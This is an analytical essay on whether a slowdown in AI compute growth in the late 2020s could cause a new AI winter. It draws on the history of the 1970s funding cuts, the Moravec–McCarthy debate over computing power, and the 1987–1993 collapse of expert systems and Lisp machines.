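# Using the history of AI winters to predict the effects of slowing compute growth

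## Computing growth, AI winters and the three predictions

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from data by performing enormous numbers of arithmetic operations, and since about 2010 developers have improved them largely by paying for more operations. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. That growth could slow in the late 2020s if chips stop getting cheaper, investors pull back or electricity runs short.

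The AI industry in its present form has never been through a slowdown in compute growth, so forecasters look to earlier downturns, especially the "AI winters", when money and people left the field. How useful the comparison is depends on what would slow down and what caused the winters.

### Compute, its uses and its growth

Compute is the computing power used to develop or run AI. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, but for large fleets of chips it is often easier to count the chips. Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the run that produces a finished model. Experimental compute goes into everything researchers try beforehand, such as small trial models, artificially generated data and unreleased models. Inference compute runs the finished model each time somebody uses it. Newer "reasoning" models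 need more inference compute because they work through many intermediate steps before they answer.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to final training runs. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Even so, a company whose compute stopped growing could considerably enlarge its biggest run by running fewer experiments.

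The level of compute is the amount available at a given moment, and compute growth is the factor by which that amount rises in a year. Growth can fall while the level stays high. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute one year, 300 the next and 900 the year after, and then growth stops. Its growth factor drops from ×3 to ×1, but it still has 900 units, the most it has ever had, and can use them every day.

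The compute stock (all working AI chips installed at a given time) is distinct from the new chips that arrive each year. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If those sales held steady instead, the stock would still rise by the same amount every quarter, less whatever owners retired. Training runs can also grow faster than the stock for a while. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock has grown about 2.2-fold a year, and notes that leading companies could keep enlarging training runs fivefold a year even if investment in the stock slowed. But if a company's stock triples each year while its largest run grows fivefold, a run that takes a tenth of the stock today will need all of it in four to five years.

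Much of the dispute about compute slowdowns is over whether capability depends on the level of compute or on its growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Their model counts training and experimental compute but not inference. In it, the pace of improvement follows compute growth, so halving the growth rate halves the rate at which time horizons lengthen. If they are right, a record stock of chips would not by itself maintain the earlier pace of progress.

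AI also improves through algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of a two- to sixfold efficiency gain a year. Its example is GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 but which does better on a range of tests.

Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* lists three possible origins of algorithmic progress. A researcher may have a theoretical insight that everyone can adopt at once. An insight may be a scale-dependent improvement, which helps only once there is enough hardware to run at large scale. Or researchers may find better algorithms by testing many candidates, which uses compute. If most progress comes from theoretical insight, it could continue through a compute slowdown.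 If it comes mostly from scale-dependent improvements or testing, it would slow along with the hardware. Epoch AI leans towards hardware as the driver but recommends holding that view only tentatively.

### What sets the rate of growth

The amount of compute that a buyer gets in a year is the money spent multiplied by price-performance, the operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. Growth rates multiply in the same way:

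growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

With round numbers, the identity gives the following.

| Change over one year | Spending | Price-performance | Compute bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | ×2 | ×1.4 | ×2.8 |
| Boom, but chips stop getting cheaper | ×2 | ×1 | ×2 |
| Spending goes flat | ×1 | ×1.4 | ×1.4 |
| Spending halves | ×0.5 | ×1.4 | ×0.7 |

At ×2.8 a year, purchases double about every eight months; at ×1.4 they take a little over two years. The stock reacts more slowly than purchases. Ignoring retirements, if purchases have been growing at ×2.8 for years and spending then goes flat, the stock still grows by about ×1.9 in the next year and ×1.7 in the year after that, before its growth rate settles towards ×1.4. If spending instead halves, the stock still rises by some 45% that year.

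Electricity limits the compute in operation, which cannot exceed the available power multiplied by the operations each watt supports. Operations per watt on leading ML hardware rise 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). If the power supply doubles every year, the limit rises ×2.8 a year. With a fixed power supply it rises ×1.4 a year, however much money operators have, and only if they replace older chips with newer ones. Price-performance happens to improve at the same rate, but it is a separate quantity, because a chip can become cheaper without becoming more efficient.

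The online forecasting essay *Slowdown After 2028* applies the identity to the largest training systems. Their raw compute was growing about 3.55 times a year, mostly because of increased spending. The essay concludes that once funding can rise no further, growth will slow to the 1.4 times a year that comes from price-performance. At the faster pace, compute grows 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase would then take about 22 years.

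One commenter on the essay objected that price-performance keeps improving when spending stops growing, because chip sellers who lose pricing power have to cut their margins and the same money then buys more. The commenter's own estimate, based on chip production instead of budgets, was a factor of about 1.56 a year. The reply was that cutting margins is a one-time saving. It could remove at most 60% of a system's cost, which would shorten the 22 years by about 2.8. The reply seems right about margins, though it does not show how fast chip production would grow. Price-performance also rises less steadily than these averages suggest. Epoch AI's dashboard shows it rising 49% a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

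### AI winters

An AI winter is a lasting fall in AI funding, staff and interest. The definition does not include capability, so AI programs can keep improving during a winter.

The phrase "AI winter" dates from 1984. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI" that year, in the middle of a boom. On the panel, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years in which every start-up failed, as did the large government programmes in the United States and Japan. Big companies would lose interest, nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were calling this the AI winter, by analogy with the nuclear winter that scientists feared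 would follow an atomic war.

AI winters are usually dated to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Haigh accepts that one began in the late 1980s and thinks it lasted about two decades, since mentions of artificial intelligence in a large body of English-language text were less than a third of their peak in 2010. He rejects the 1970s winter in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, while the society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Membership is evidence about people and interest but weak evidence about funding, and Haigh allows that the few laboratories that depended on large military contracts may have suffered.

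According to the compute-starvation account, early AI failed mainly because its computers were far too weak for what researchers were trying to do. Epoch AI makes a modern version of this argument, that impressive results came only once computing was cheap enough for simple, general methods to work.

### The three predictions

Suppose compute growth falls sharply, say from ×2.8 to ×1.4 a year. One prediction is a new AI winter. Slower compute growth would bring smaller gains, which would disappoint investors who had paid for large ones. They would then withdraw funding, cutting compute and research further. In a winter, spending on AI chips and research would fall for several years, not just level off. Companies would lay off researchers whom nobody else hires, student numbers and conference attendance would drop, and researchers would again rename their projects, as McDermott described.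 A crash in share prices or the failure of one large company would not be enough to count as a winter.

A halt in capability gains would not amount to an AI winter either. Bengio and colleagues worked with the OECD to develop scenarios for 2030, and in one of them progress stalls, with a steep drop in AI investment as one of several possible causes. They compare this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots. Airlines still went on to carry far more people at that speed.

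The second prediction is a plateau, meaning continued but much slower gains that come mainly from better algorithms. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, predicts a mild version, in which limits on compute slow the growth of time horizons somewhat and more investment in algorithms makes up part of the difference. Bengio and colleagues likewise expect that if companies cut investment, gains would depend more heavily on algorithmic progress. They compare their "progress slows" scenario to antibiotics, where discoveries came quickly from the 1940s to the 1960s and then became rare once researchers had found the easy ones.

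A plateau would show up mostly in the measurements. Time horizons would take longer to double. If they followed compute growth as Whitfill and colleagues propose, a fall in that growth from ×2.8 to ×1.4 would make each doubling take about three times as long, because on a logarithmic scale ×1.4 is about a third of ×2.8. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, would rise by clearly less than its recent 14 points a year. Meanwhile, the compute needed for a given level of performance would keep falling, and research staff and budgets would hold roughly steady. If the compute needed stopped falling too, the result would be closer to a stall.

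The remaining prediction is that progress continues on capacity already built. If investors leave, the chips' owners, or whoever buys the chips out of bankruptcy, can still use them for larger training runs, experiments and inference. Data centres already under construction would also keep opening, since a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. The signs would be purchases that slow or fall while capability keeps to its earlier trend, chips that stay busy, and lower rental prices that draw in users who could not afford them before. Bengio and colleagues also have a "progress continues" scenario, but in it compute keeps growing up to 2030. If a capability index and chip sales both rose, that would be evidence for their scenario and would leave this prediction untested.

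A plateau would be hard to distinguish from continued progress at first. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected that a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 would not make progress obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn to use large systems well and because diminishing returns to algorithmic research on a fixed stock of compute set in gradually. With low confidence, the same commenter guessed that a complete pause in compute growth and hiring would take two or three years to halve the rate of algorithmic progress. Two years of good progress after a slowdown would therefore be weak evidence that progress will continue. A winter can coincide with either outcome, since it is a matter of money and people rather than capability.

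### What an argument from history has to show

A past AI winter is evidence about a future slowdown only if its cause is present now or plausibly coming, and really had the effect people attribute to it.

The 1973 Lighthill report may not have had the effect often claimed for it. The British research council commissioned it from the mathematician Sir James Lighthill, and it is usually said to have destroyed support for AI in Britain and then made funders elsewhere sceptical. Haigh finds it unclear how, or even whether, an attack on one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh set off an international collapse. In the same year, the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from paying for work without a direct military purpose, which would have reduced funding for American AI laboratories whatever Lighthill wrote.

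The 1970s winter only partly meets the other condition, that the cause be present now. Haigh gives three reasons why AI was vulnerable to changes in government mood: a handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and for decades they produced little with clear commercial potential. AI now has commercial products, and Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million people who use leading systems every week. But the work is again concentrated in a few organisations, and the computers cost far more than they did then.

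Compute starvation is a claim about the level of compute, whereas forecasters worry about a fall in its growth. Computers were weak in 1974, but those in use during a 2030 slowdown would be the most powerful ever built, and their number would probably still be rising. Anyone who predicts a new winter from the compute starvation of 1974 therefore also has to show that present methods need much more compute before they become profitable, and that slower growth would put that amount decades away instead of years.

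## The cuts of 1966 to 1974 and the claim that early AI lacked computing power

Early AI research depended on government money, and its first downturn was largely the result of decisions by a few funding bodies. American agencies lost interest in machine translation after a critical report in 1966. Britain's research council turned against much of AI after the Lighthill report, and at about the same time Congress narrowed what the Pentagon could pay for. A shortage of computing power was not prominent among the reasons the funders and their advisers gave.

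### What the funders cut and why

In October 1963, after paying for machine translation for about a decade, the Pentagon, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the government had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and closely related subjects, and was spending about $13 million a year on translation of all kinds. The committee found no shortage of translators. The US Employment Service had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The government's translation bureau had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

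Machine translation was also worse than human translation and no cheaper. In a test on physics texts, readers of raw machine output scored 29% lower on comprehension and read 21% more slowly than readers of a human translation. The Air Force's system, which relied on human editors to repair the output, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Contract translators charged $33, and the government bureau charged $16 per 1,000 words of English. Faster computers would have helped little, because much of the Air Force's cost came from assembling the finished document, with its figures and equations, and copying it.

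Victor Yngve of MIT told the committee that fully automatic translation would come one day but needed basic knowledge that nobody yet had. He expected rapid advances in computer technology to make it economical if it proved possible at all, but he still could not give a date.

ALPAC recommended supporting computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, as a science that need not promise practical translation. Colleagues at the Academy feared that agencies would read the report as a reason to stop funding this work as well as machine translation, so Pierce added a figure of $2.5–3 million a year, more than the $2 million or so that machine translation and related work had averaged. The fear had some basis. Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, found machine translation projects at only a small number of American institutions, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown University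 and the CIA. Hutchins (1996) notes that most funded research on language processing had been devoted to full-scale machine translation, which left the wider field exposed to cuts. Some American projects continued, including one at Wayne State University, according to *ALPAC report*, a history by the translation company Pangeanic.

In Britain, the Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman wanted an outsider's opinion. The AI group in Edinburgh was also pressing for a PDP-10, the Digital Equipment Corporation machine that most American AI researchers used. Lighthill (1973) described his survey, the *Lighthill Report*, as a lay person's view after two months of reading and correspondence. He divided the field into practical automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and a "bridge" category between them that he called building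 robots, which included general problem solving, hand-eye coordination and conversation in ordinary language. He found respectable if disappointing progress in the first two categories and very little in the bridge.

Lighthill's general explanation was the combinatorial explosion, meaning that the number of ways to combine facts or moves grows very rapidly as a problem gets larger. He concluded that programs did well only where programmers had supplied a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. After 25 years of work, the best chess programs played like experienced club amateurs, and he credited even that to the human skill built into their scoring of positions.

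Lighthill did write that limited computer power was one reason why robots worked only in miniature worlds such as a chessboard or a table of coloured blocks. Terry Winograd's program, which conversed about such a table, needed a large computer just to keep up a slow conversation. But Lighthill did not think bigger machines would rescue the field. He reported that theorem-proving researchers themselves blamed the combinatorial explosion for "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

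He gave no recommendations with cost estimates and left the decisions to the Council. An overview published with a later copy of the report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI, lasting almost a decade, among British academics and at the Council. Haigh mainly doubts the report's effect in other countries.

The American cuts of the early 1970s came instead from Congress's ban on military-funded research without a direct military purpose. The ban applied to every field funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, which had supported the largest American AI laboratories. It involved no judgement about AI or its computers. How much money the laboratories lost is uncertain. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, accepts the conventional dating of the first AI winter, from the mid-1970s to 1980, and blames the winter on the failure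 of logic-based methods to cope with the richness of real-world problems. He does not mention computing power.

### Moravec's case for more computing power

The claim that early AI lacked computing power comes mainly from Hans Moravec, who worked on computer vision at Stanford in the 1970s. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, began with animals. Intelligence had evolved separately in octopuses, birds and mammals, so he reasoned that it could not be extraordinarily difficult to design. He also assumed that nervous systems waste little, because surplus neurons use up energy. If so, the amount of processing in a brain is a fair measure of how much its tasks require.

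Moravec then estimated the computing power needed for vision. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye handles some ten images a second. The visual cortex is about 1,000 times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting an edge. Multiplying the three figures gives 10 billion operations a second, each on one point of the image. A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds to carry out one such operation across a million-point image, or about 6,250 points a second, so it was about 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this factor to roughly 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

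Moravec made a second estimate using information theory. He took 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits a second for the brain. He put the PDP-10 at no more than 10 million bits a second, since many different sequences of instructions end in the same result, and called the gap about a million-fold. A researcher who shared the machine and wrote in a convenient programming language had far less than the PDP-10's full rate.

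The shortage, in his view, also misdirected research. People spent years looking for methods that needed little computation, though such methods might not exist, much as early aircraft builders struggled with engines too heavy for their power. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. More computing would let researchers test computationally demanding methods against each other and refine the ones that worked. The price of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years, and he forecast a further 1,000-fold fall over the next ten, which would make human-equivalent hardware available for a million dollars by 1986.

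Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, argued that AI researchers rarely talked about their lack of computing power because they had first hoped that clever mathematics and better machines would soon make up the difference, and later feared that admitting the gap would make AI look impractical and cost them funding. As a result, they worked on weaker machines than they had to. The largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as the standard PDP-10 and cost around $10 million, compared with $500,000 for a PDP-10 when new.

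Two decades later, Moravec repeated the exercise in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998). A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Detecting a million of them ten times a second, as the retina does, takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it would need 100 million MIPS.

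Moravec's 1976 and 1998 estimates are close for the retina, but the whole-brain figure rose about a hundredfold between them. The 1976 calculation treated the PDP-10 as a machine of about one MIPS, and its timings imply that a single edge-detecting operation at the eye's speed would need 1,600 PDP-10s, or about 1,600 MIPS. The 1998 figure was 1,000 MIPS. Moravec's retina estimate had practical experience behind it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his laboratory's PDP-10 was far too weak for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time.

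His forecast date also slipped. In 1998 the most powerful supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS, a few per cent of the speed he by then thought necessary. His later growth rates, a doubling every two years in the 1970s and every 18 months in the 1980s, imply a gain of about 64-fold between 1976 and 1986, compared with the 1,000-fold he had forecast.

### Search, perception and missing ideas

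Lighthill's objection is easiest to see in a program that chooses among ten options at each step and examines every possible sequence. One step gives 10 sequences, two steps give 100, and *n* steps give 10 to the power *n*. A computer 1,000 times as fast can examine 1,000 times as many sequences in the same time, and since 1,000 is 10 × 10 × 10, the program looks just three steps further ahead. At a doubling every two years, that gain takes ten doublings, or about 20 years. In general:

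extra steps = log(increase in compute) ÷ log(options per step)

Closing Moravec's entire million-fold gap would add six steps.

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought Lighthill had misunderstood the field. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that they usually used "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it. If a heuristic safely discards seven of the ten options at each step, the same 1,000-fold increase in compute adds about 6.3 steps instead of three. In this example, better methods and faster machines multiply each other's value, so a success can't be attributed entirely to either.

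A few extra steps can also matter a great deal. Moravec reported in 1978 that a chess program from Northwestern University had won the Minnesota Open the year before, running on a computer about 20 times as fast as those previously used for chess. With ten options per step, a 20-fold speedup adds only about 1.3 steps. This was one tournament, and the programmers had probably improved the program as well, but it beat expert players only five years after Lighthill had called chess results discouraging.

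Early vision doesn't branch in this way. The amount of work is the number of image points multiplied by the operations on each, so 1,000 times the compute does the same job 1,000 times as fast. The 160-second operation on the PDP-10 would take 0.16 seconds, or about six images a second, close to the eye's ten. Moravec wrote in *Ripples and Puddles* that the idea of existing hardware being sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

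Learning is harder to classify. Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion applied to it too, and noted that programs could learn to recognise spoken words only from tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits. Moravec's answer in 1976 was to build in stages. Choosing 12 components from ten options each gives a trillion combinations, but four groups of three give only 4,000, plus some effort to plan how the groups fit together. This requires a good way of dividing the problem, and McCarthy listed splitting a problem into weakly connected parts among the things AI still had to work out. In correspondence with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), Moravec argued that McCarthy and others had tried to copy only the conscious surface of thought, and that the unconscious part needs trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

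In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy disputed the claim that AI was held back by a lack of computing power. He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and thought that existing computers might already be enough if programmed well. He allowed that the shortest route might still include Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power. But he pointed out that if brute force could solve vision, a slow computer could demonstrate it by running for longer. By Moravec's own figures, fully processing one picture would take a PDP-10 160,000 seconds, or nearly two days, and a newer model about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able to demonstrate the solution.

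That objection defeats the simplest version of the account, in which researchers knew what to compute and lacked only the computing power. It is weaker against Moravec's point about experiments. At two days a picture, testing one method on 100 pictures would occupy a PDP-10 for about six months, which is too slow for finding good methods. The shortage that mattered most was in what AI companies now call experimental compute. Later gains from scale have made Moravec's version more persuasive. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes a vision researcher who took up his argument after a simple system with far more training compute beat the researcher's carefully designed one in 2021.

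### What the account implies for the late 2020s

Even in this stronger form, the claim that early AI lacked computing power does not explain well when the cuts came. According to Moravec, computer power doubled every two years through the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, so it grew as fast when agencies were generous as when they cut funding. The computers of 1974 were also far more powerful than those of 1960. A shortage of computing power can explain why results fell short of promises, but the timing of the cuts depended on the funders' patience and on politics.

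The AI laboratories' own machines are a partial exception. Moravec found that advanced AI systems stayed at about one MIPS for decades while the rest of the industry's computers got faster, so the computing power available to them had stopped growing. But faster computers were on sale throughout. If the laboratories lacked them, it was partly because sponsors would not buy them or researchers did not dare to ask for them, and to that extent low funding caused the low compute.

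Compute that doubles every two years grows about 1.4× a year, which is also how fast the compute bought with a flat budget grows today. Compute grew at that pace during both the boom of the 1960s and the cuts that followed, so the pace alone cannot predict a winter. To predict one, we must also assume that available compute will still be far below what the promised results require. If that requirement stays fixed, closing the gap takes log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth factor) years, which gives the following times.

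| Required compute ÷ available compute | Years at ×2.8 a year | Years at ×1.4 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 20.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.4 | 41.1 |

If the gap is tenfold, a slowdown makes investors wait less than five extra years, which well-funded companies might survive. If it is 1,000-fold, the extra wait is about fourteen years, and investors become much more likely to withdraw their money for a long time.

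It would be evidence of a large gap if, on a commercially important task, each tenfold increase in compute brought only a small, steady gain and left systems well short of useful reliability. That would suggest the task behaves like search. Heavy losses would also be evidence of a large gap if companies could justify their spending only by pointing to much larger future models. Profits from existing systems would be evidence against one. So would a system that already does the promised work but costs too much to run, since ordinary improvements in chips would then make it cheap enough to use. Algorithmic progress would shrink the gap.

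Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power suggests that any remaining hardware gap is small. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) put the brain at 100 trillion instructions a second and predicted that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s. Nvidia rates its H100 chip, released in 2022, at nearly 1,000 trillion low-precision operations a second. The units don't match exactly, and Moravec's estimate changed a hundredfold in two decades, so it could change again. It also covers only running a finished system, and finding and training one takes far more computing power. McCarthy's doubt remains too, because if the necessary ideas are missing, this kind of calculation can't show how much computing power AI needs.

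The computing power an AI system needs also depends on what the system competes with. In 1966 human translators would do better work than machine translation for $33 per 1,000 words or less, and even free computing would not have removed the cost of the human editors who corrected the machine's output. Companies selling AI in the late 2020s face the same comparison for each task. Where a system already does acceptable work for less than a person charges, the business can survive slower compute growth. The companies at risk are those whose investors are counting on tasks that no existing system can do.

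## The collapse of expert systems and Lisp machines, 1987 to 1993

AI gained its first large group of commercial customers in the early 1980s. They bought expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on one narrow subject, and many developed them on expensive workstations designed for the Lisp programming language. The expert system and Lisp workstation businesses both began to fail around 1987, although computers were getting cheaper every year. Slower growth in computing power therefore cannot explain this AI winter, and most of the evidence suggests that disappointed customers caused it.

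### Expert systems and their buyers

An expert system stored its knowledge as a list of if-then rules, which programmers wrote down after questioning specialists. A separate general program, called an inference engine, applied the rules, working either forwards from the facts of a case or backwards from a possible answer to the facts that would support it. Gabriel (2024), in *AI*, quotes a rule from MYCIN, a Stanford system of the 1970s that helped doctors choose antibiotics: if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, then it is probably bacteroides, with a certainty of 0.6 on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a history of the AI companies of the 1980s, rates MYCIN's recommendations as about as accurate as a physician's.

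Expert-system companies sold programs that relied on narrow, hand-supplied knowledge, a reliance Lighthill had criticised. These programs avoided much of the combinatorial explosion because good rules left little need for search.

The best-known commercial success was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to check orders for its VAX computers. Customers chose from a wide range of components, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out an essential one. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which created a bottleneck, and many attempts to automate the work had failed. In 1980, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues delivered a system with about 750 rules. Polit, who worked at Digital, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that the company's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from the university, before they could maintain it themselves.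 By the mid-1980s, XCON had 2,500 rules and configured every VAX-11 system that Digital made in the United States. Later accounts usually put the savings at $25 million to $40 million a year.

American Express had a similar success with a program that helped its staff spot fraudulent card use. Weinreb, in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, cites a reported return of 45–67%. Other companies hoped to replace retiring specialists with expert systems. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii, 1988) includes cases from IBM, Toyota and the British National Health Service, though Feigenbaum had co-founded two of the companies selling the software.

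Estimates typically put investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985, according to Senator. Phillips puts sales that year at $74 million and warns that published figures for the industry varied widely. Part of the gap between investment and sales is probably money that companies such as IBM and General Motors spent on systems for their own use.

Forecasts made in 1986 for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, but actual revenue was about $400 million. Gabriel, who founded a Lisp software company in 1984, recalls that when he and a co-founder prepared market forecasts for investors, they looked for "the most outrageous predictions of market sizes that didn't revolt us as scientists".

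### The rise and fall of Lisp machines

Unlike expert systems, Lisp machines began as a response to a shortage of computing power. Lisp stores both data and programs as chains of small memory cells that can grow while a program runs. This suits problems whose structure isn't known in advance, but it uses a lot of memory. Weinreb recalls that fifteen researchers shared one computer at MIT's AI laboratory, and a PDP-10 program could address only about a megabyte. Tom Knight, Richard Greenblatt and Jack Holloway therefore designed a computer for a single user. Its hardware checked the type of each piece of data, and its instructions made Lisp programs more compact. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reproduces Knight's comparison of one short program, which took up 576 bits on a PDP-10 and 160 on his machine.

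People from the laboratory started two rival companies in 1980, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). LMI's first machines cost about $100,000 each. Texas Instruments and Xerox also entered the market. According to Phillips, total sales rose from $85 million in 1985 to $200 million in 1986, and Symbolics made 58% of the 1986 sales. Symbolics's main customers were research groups, many of which depended on military grants.

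Ordinary workstations were improving quickly by then. *Information Processing* reported in 1986 that a workstation priced at $40,000 in 1981 was selling for $10,000. At that rate, the computing a dollar could buy grew about 1.3 times a year, close to the 1.4 times for AI chips now. In July 1987 Sun Microsystems launched workstations that it said matched a Digital VAX 8800 at a tenth of the price, according to *Sun Microsystems Introduces Sun-4 Series Of Workstations* (Dow Jones News Service, 1987).

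According to Weinreb, who co-founded Symbolics, conventional workstations became a threat because programmers found ways to run Lisp well enough on them and because Sun could use processors from much larger chip makers, whose pace of improvement Symbolics struggled to match. In 1988 a Symbolics 3600-series machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a Sun that could handle Lisp development started at $14,000 and also ran a great deal of other software.

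Symbolics's product revenue fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $55.6 million in fiscal 1988, a 45% drop. Revenue from training and other services doubled over the same period, but only to $25.5 million. About 7,000 Lisp machines were in use worldwide by 1988, and Phillips thinks everyone who wanted one already had it.

LMI filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987. Texas Instruments, which had bought a quarter of LMI four years earlier, lost money on its AI business in 1987. Tech Monitor attributes part of the loss to the bankruptcy of a major customer, presumably LMI. Phillips dates Symbolics's bankruptcy filing to 28 January 1993, but Computer History Wiki's *Symbolics* gives 1996. By 1999 an ordinary Digital workstation could emulate a Symbolics machine at about its original speed.

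The leading sellers of expert-system software lasted longer, as Senator's account of their fates shows.

| Company | Main product | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| LMI | Lisp machines | Bankrupt in 1987 |
| Symbolics | Lisp machines | Bankrupt in 1993 |
| Carnegie Group | Expert-system tools | Sold to the British company Logica in 1998 |
| Inference | Expert-system tools | Sold in 1999 |
| Teknowledge | Expert-system tools | Closed between 2007 and 2010 |
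| IntelliCorp | Expert-system tools | Sold its assets in 2019 |

The software companies could move their programs to cheaper computers, while the hardware companies had to compete with those computers. None of the software companies grew as their investors had hoped.

### Why customers lost interest

Keeping an expert system up to date was expensive. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, which is about twelve every working day. Faster computers would not have reduced the number of changes needed. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital began rewriting it in a new language. Polit thought upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and Digital trained people for it with a 14-week course and then a nine-month apprenticeship.

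Expert systems were also brittle, meaning their answers became unreliable at the edge of the subject their rules covered. They had no common sense to fall back on and could not learn from mistakes. Fixing this may have required learning from data with far more computing power than anyone had, as a defender of the compute-starvation account could argue. But computers were faster in 1987 than when the boom began, so a shortage of computing power does not explain why sales fell when they did.

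Even a system that worked might do little for its user. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which is only a small part of a doctor's job. If diagnosis took a tenth of the working day, a perfect diagnostic program could save at most a tenth of the doctor's time. Large companies kept their useful data in databases that Lisp programs could not easily reach. Phillips concludes that customers put very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s into regular use. Suppliers had expected to sell finished software but had to do much of the installation themselves. Custom work made up 90% of Carnegie Group's revenue in 1986.

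Cheap workstations ruined the Lisp-machine companies but should have helped expert-system companies, whose customers no longer needed a $100,000 computer. Gabriel says that there were plenty of good versions of Lisp for ordinary hardware by 1987, and that AI companies still blamed the language for their failures. If the price of computing had been the main obstacle, expert-system sales should have grown as computers got cheaper. Sales disappointed anyway, which is the best evidence that demand was weak for other reasons.

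Symbolics also had management problems. It delivered one generation of machines a year late and the next one two years late, and it signed long leases on offices it turned out not to need. Cuts in military research funding in the late 1980s took away customers at about the same time as Sun did. It is hard to say how much of the collapse each of these caused, but none of them resulted from a slowdown in computing power.

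### Senator's comparison with language models

Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, a technology fails to meet inflated expectations, funders withdraw, companies shut pilot projects, and researchers stop using the term AI in their proposals. He puts expert systems in this category. In realism, expectations fall slowly as people learn what the technology does well and use it as one component of larger systems. In an explosion, the boom turns out to be justified, as the internet's eventually was. He thinks realism is the most likely ending for language models, and he hopes for it.

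The expert systems boom also ended with some realism. Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products, so the technique outlived most of the companies that had promoted it. This suggests that Senator's endings can happen to different parts of a boom at once, since investors in Symbolics lost their money while Digital had a working program.

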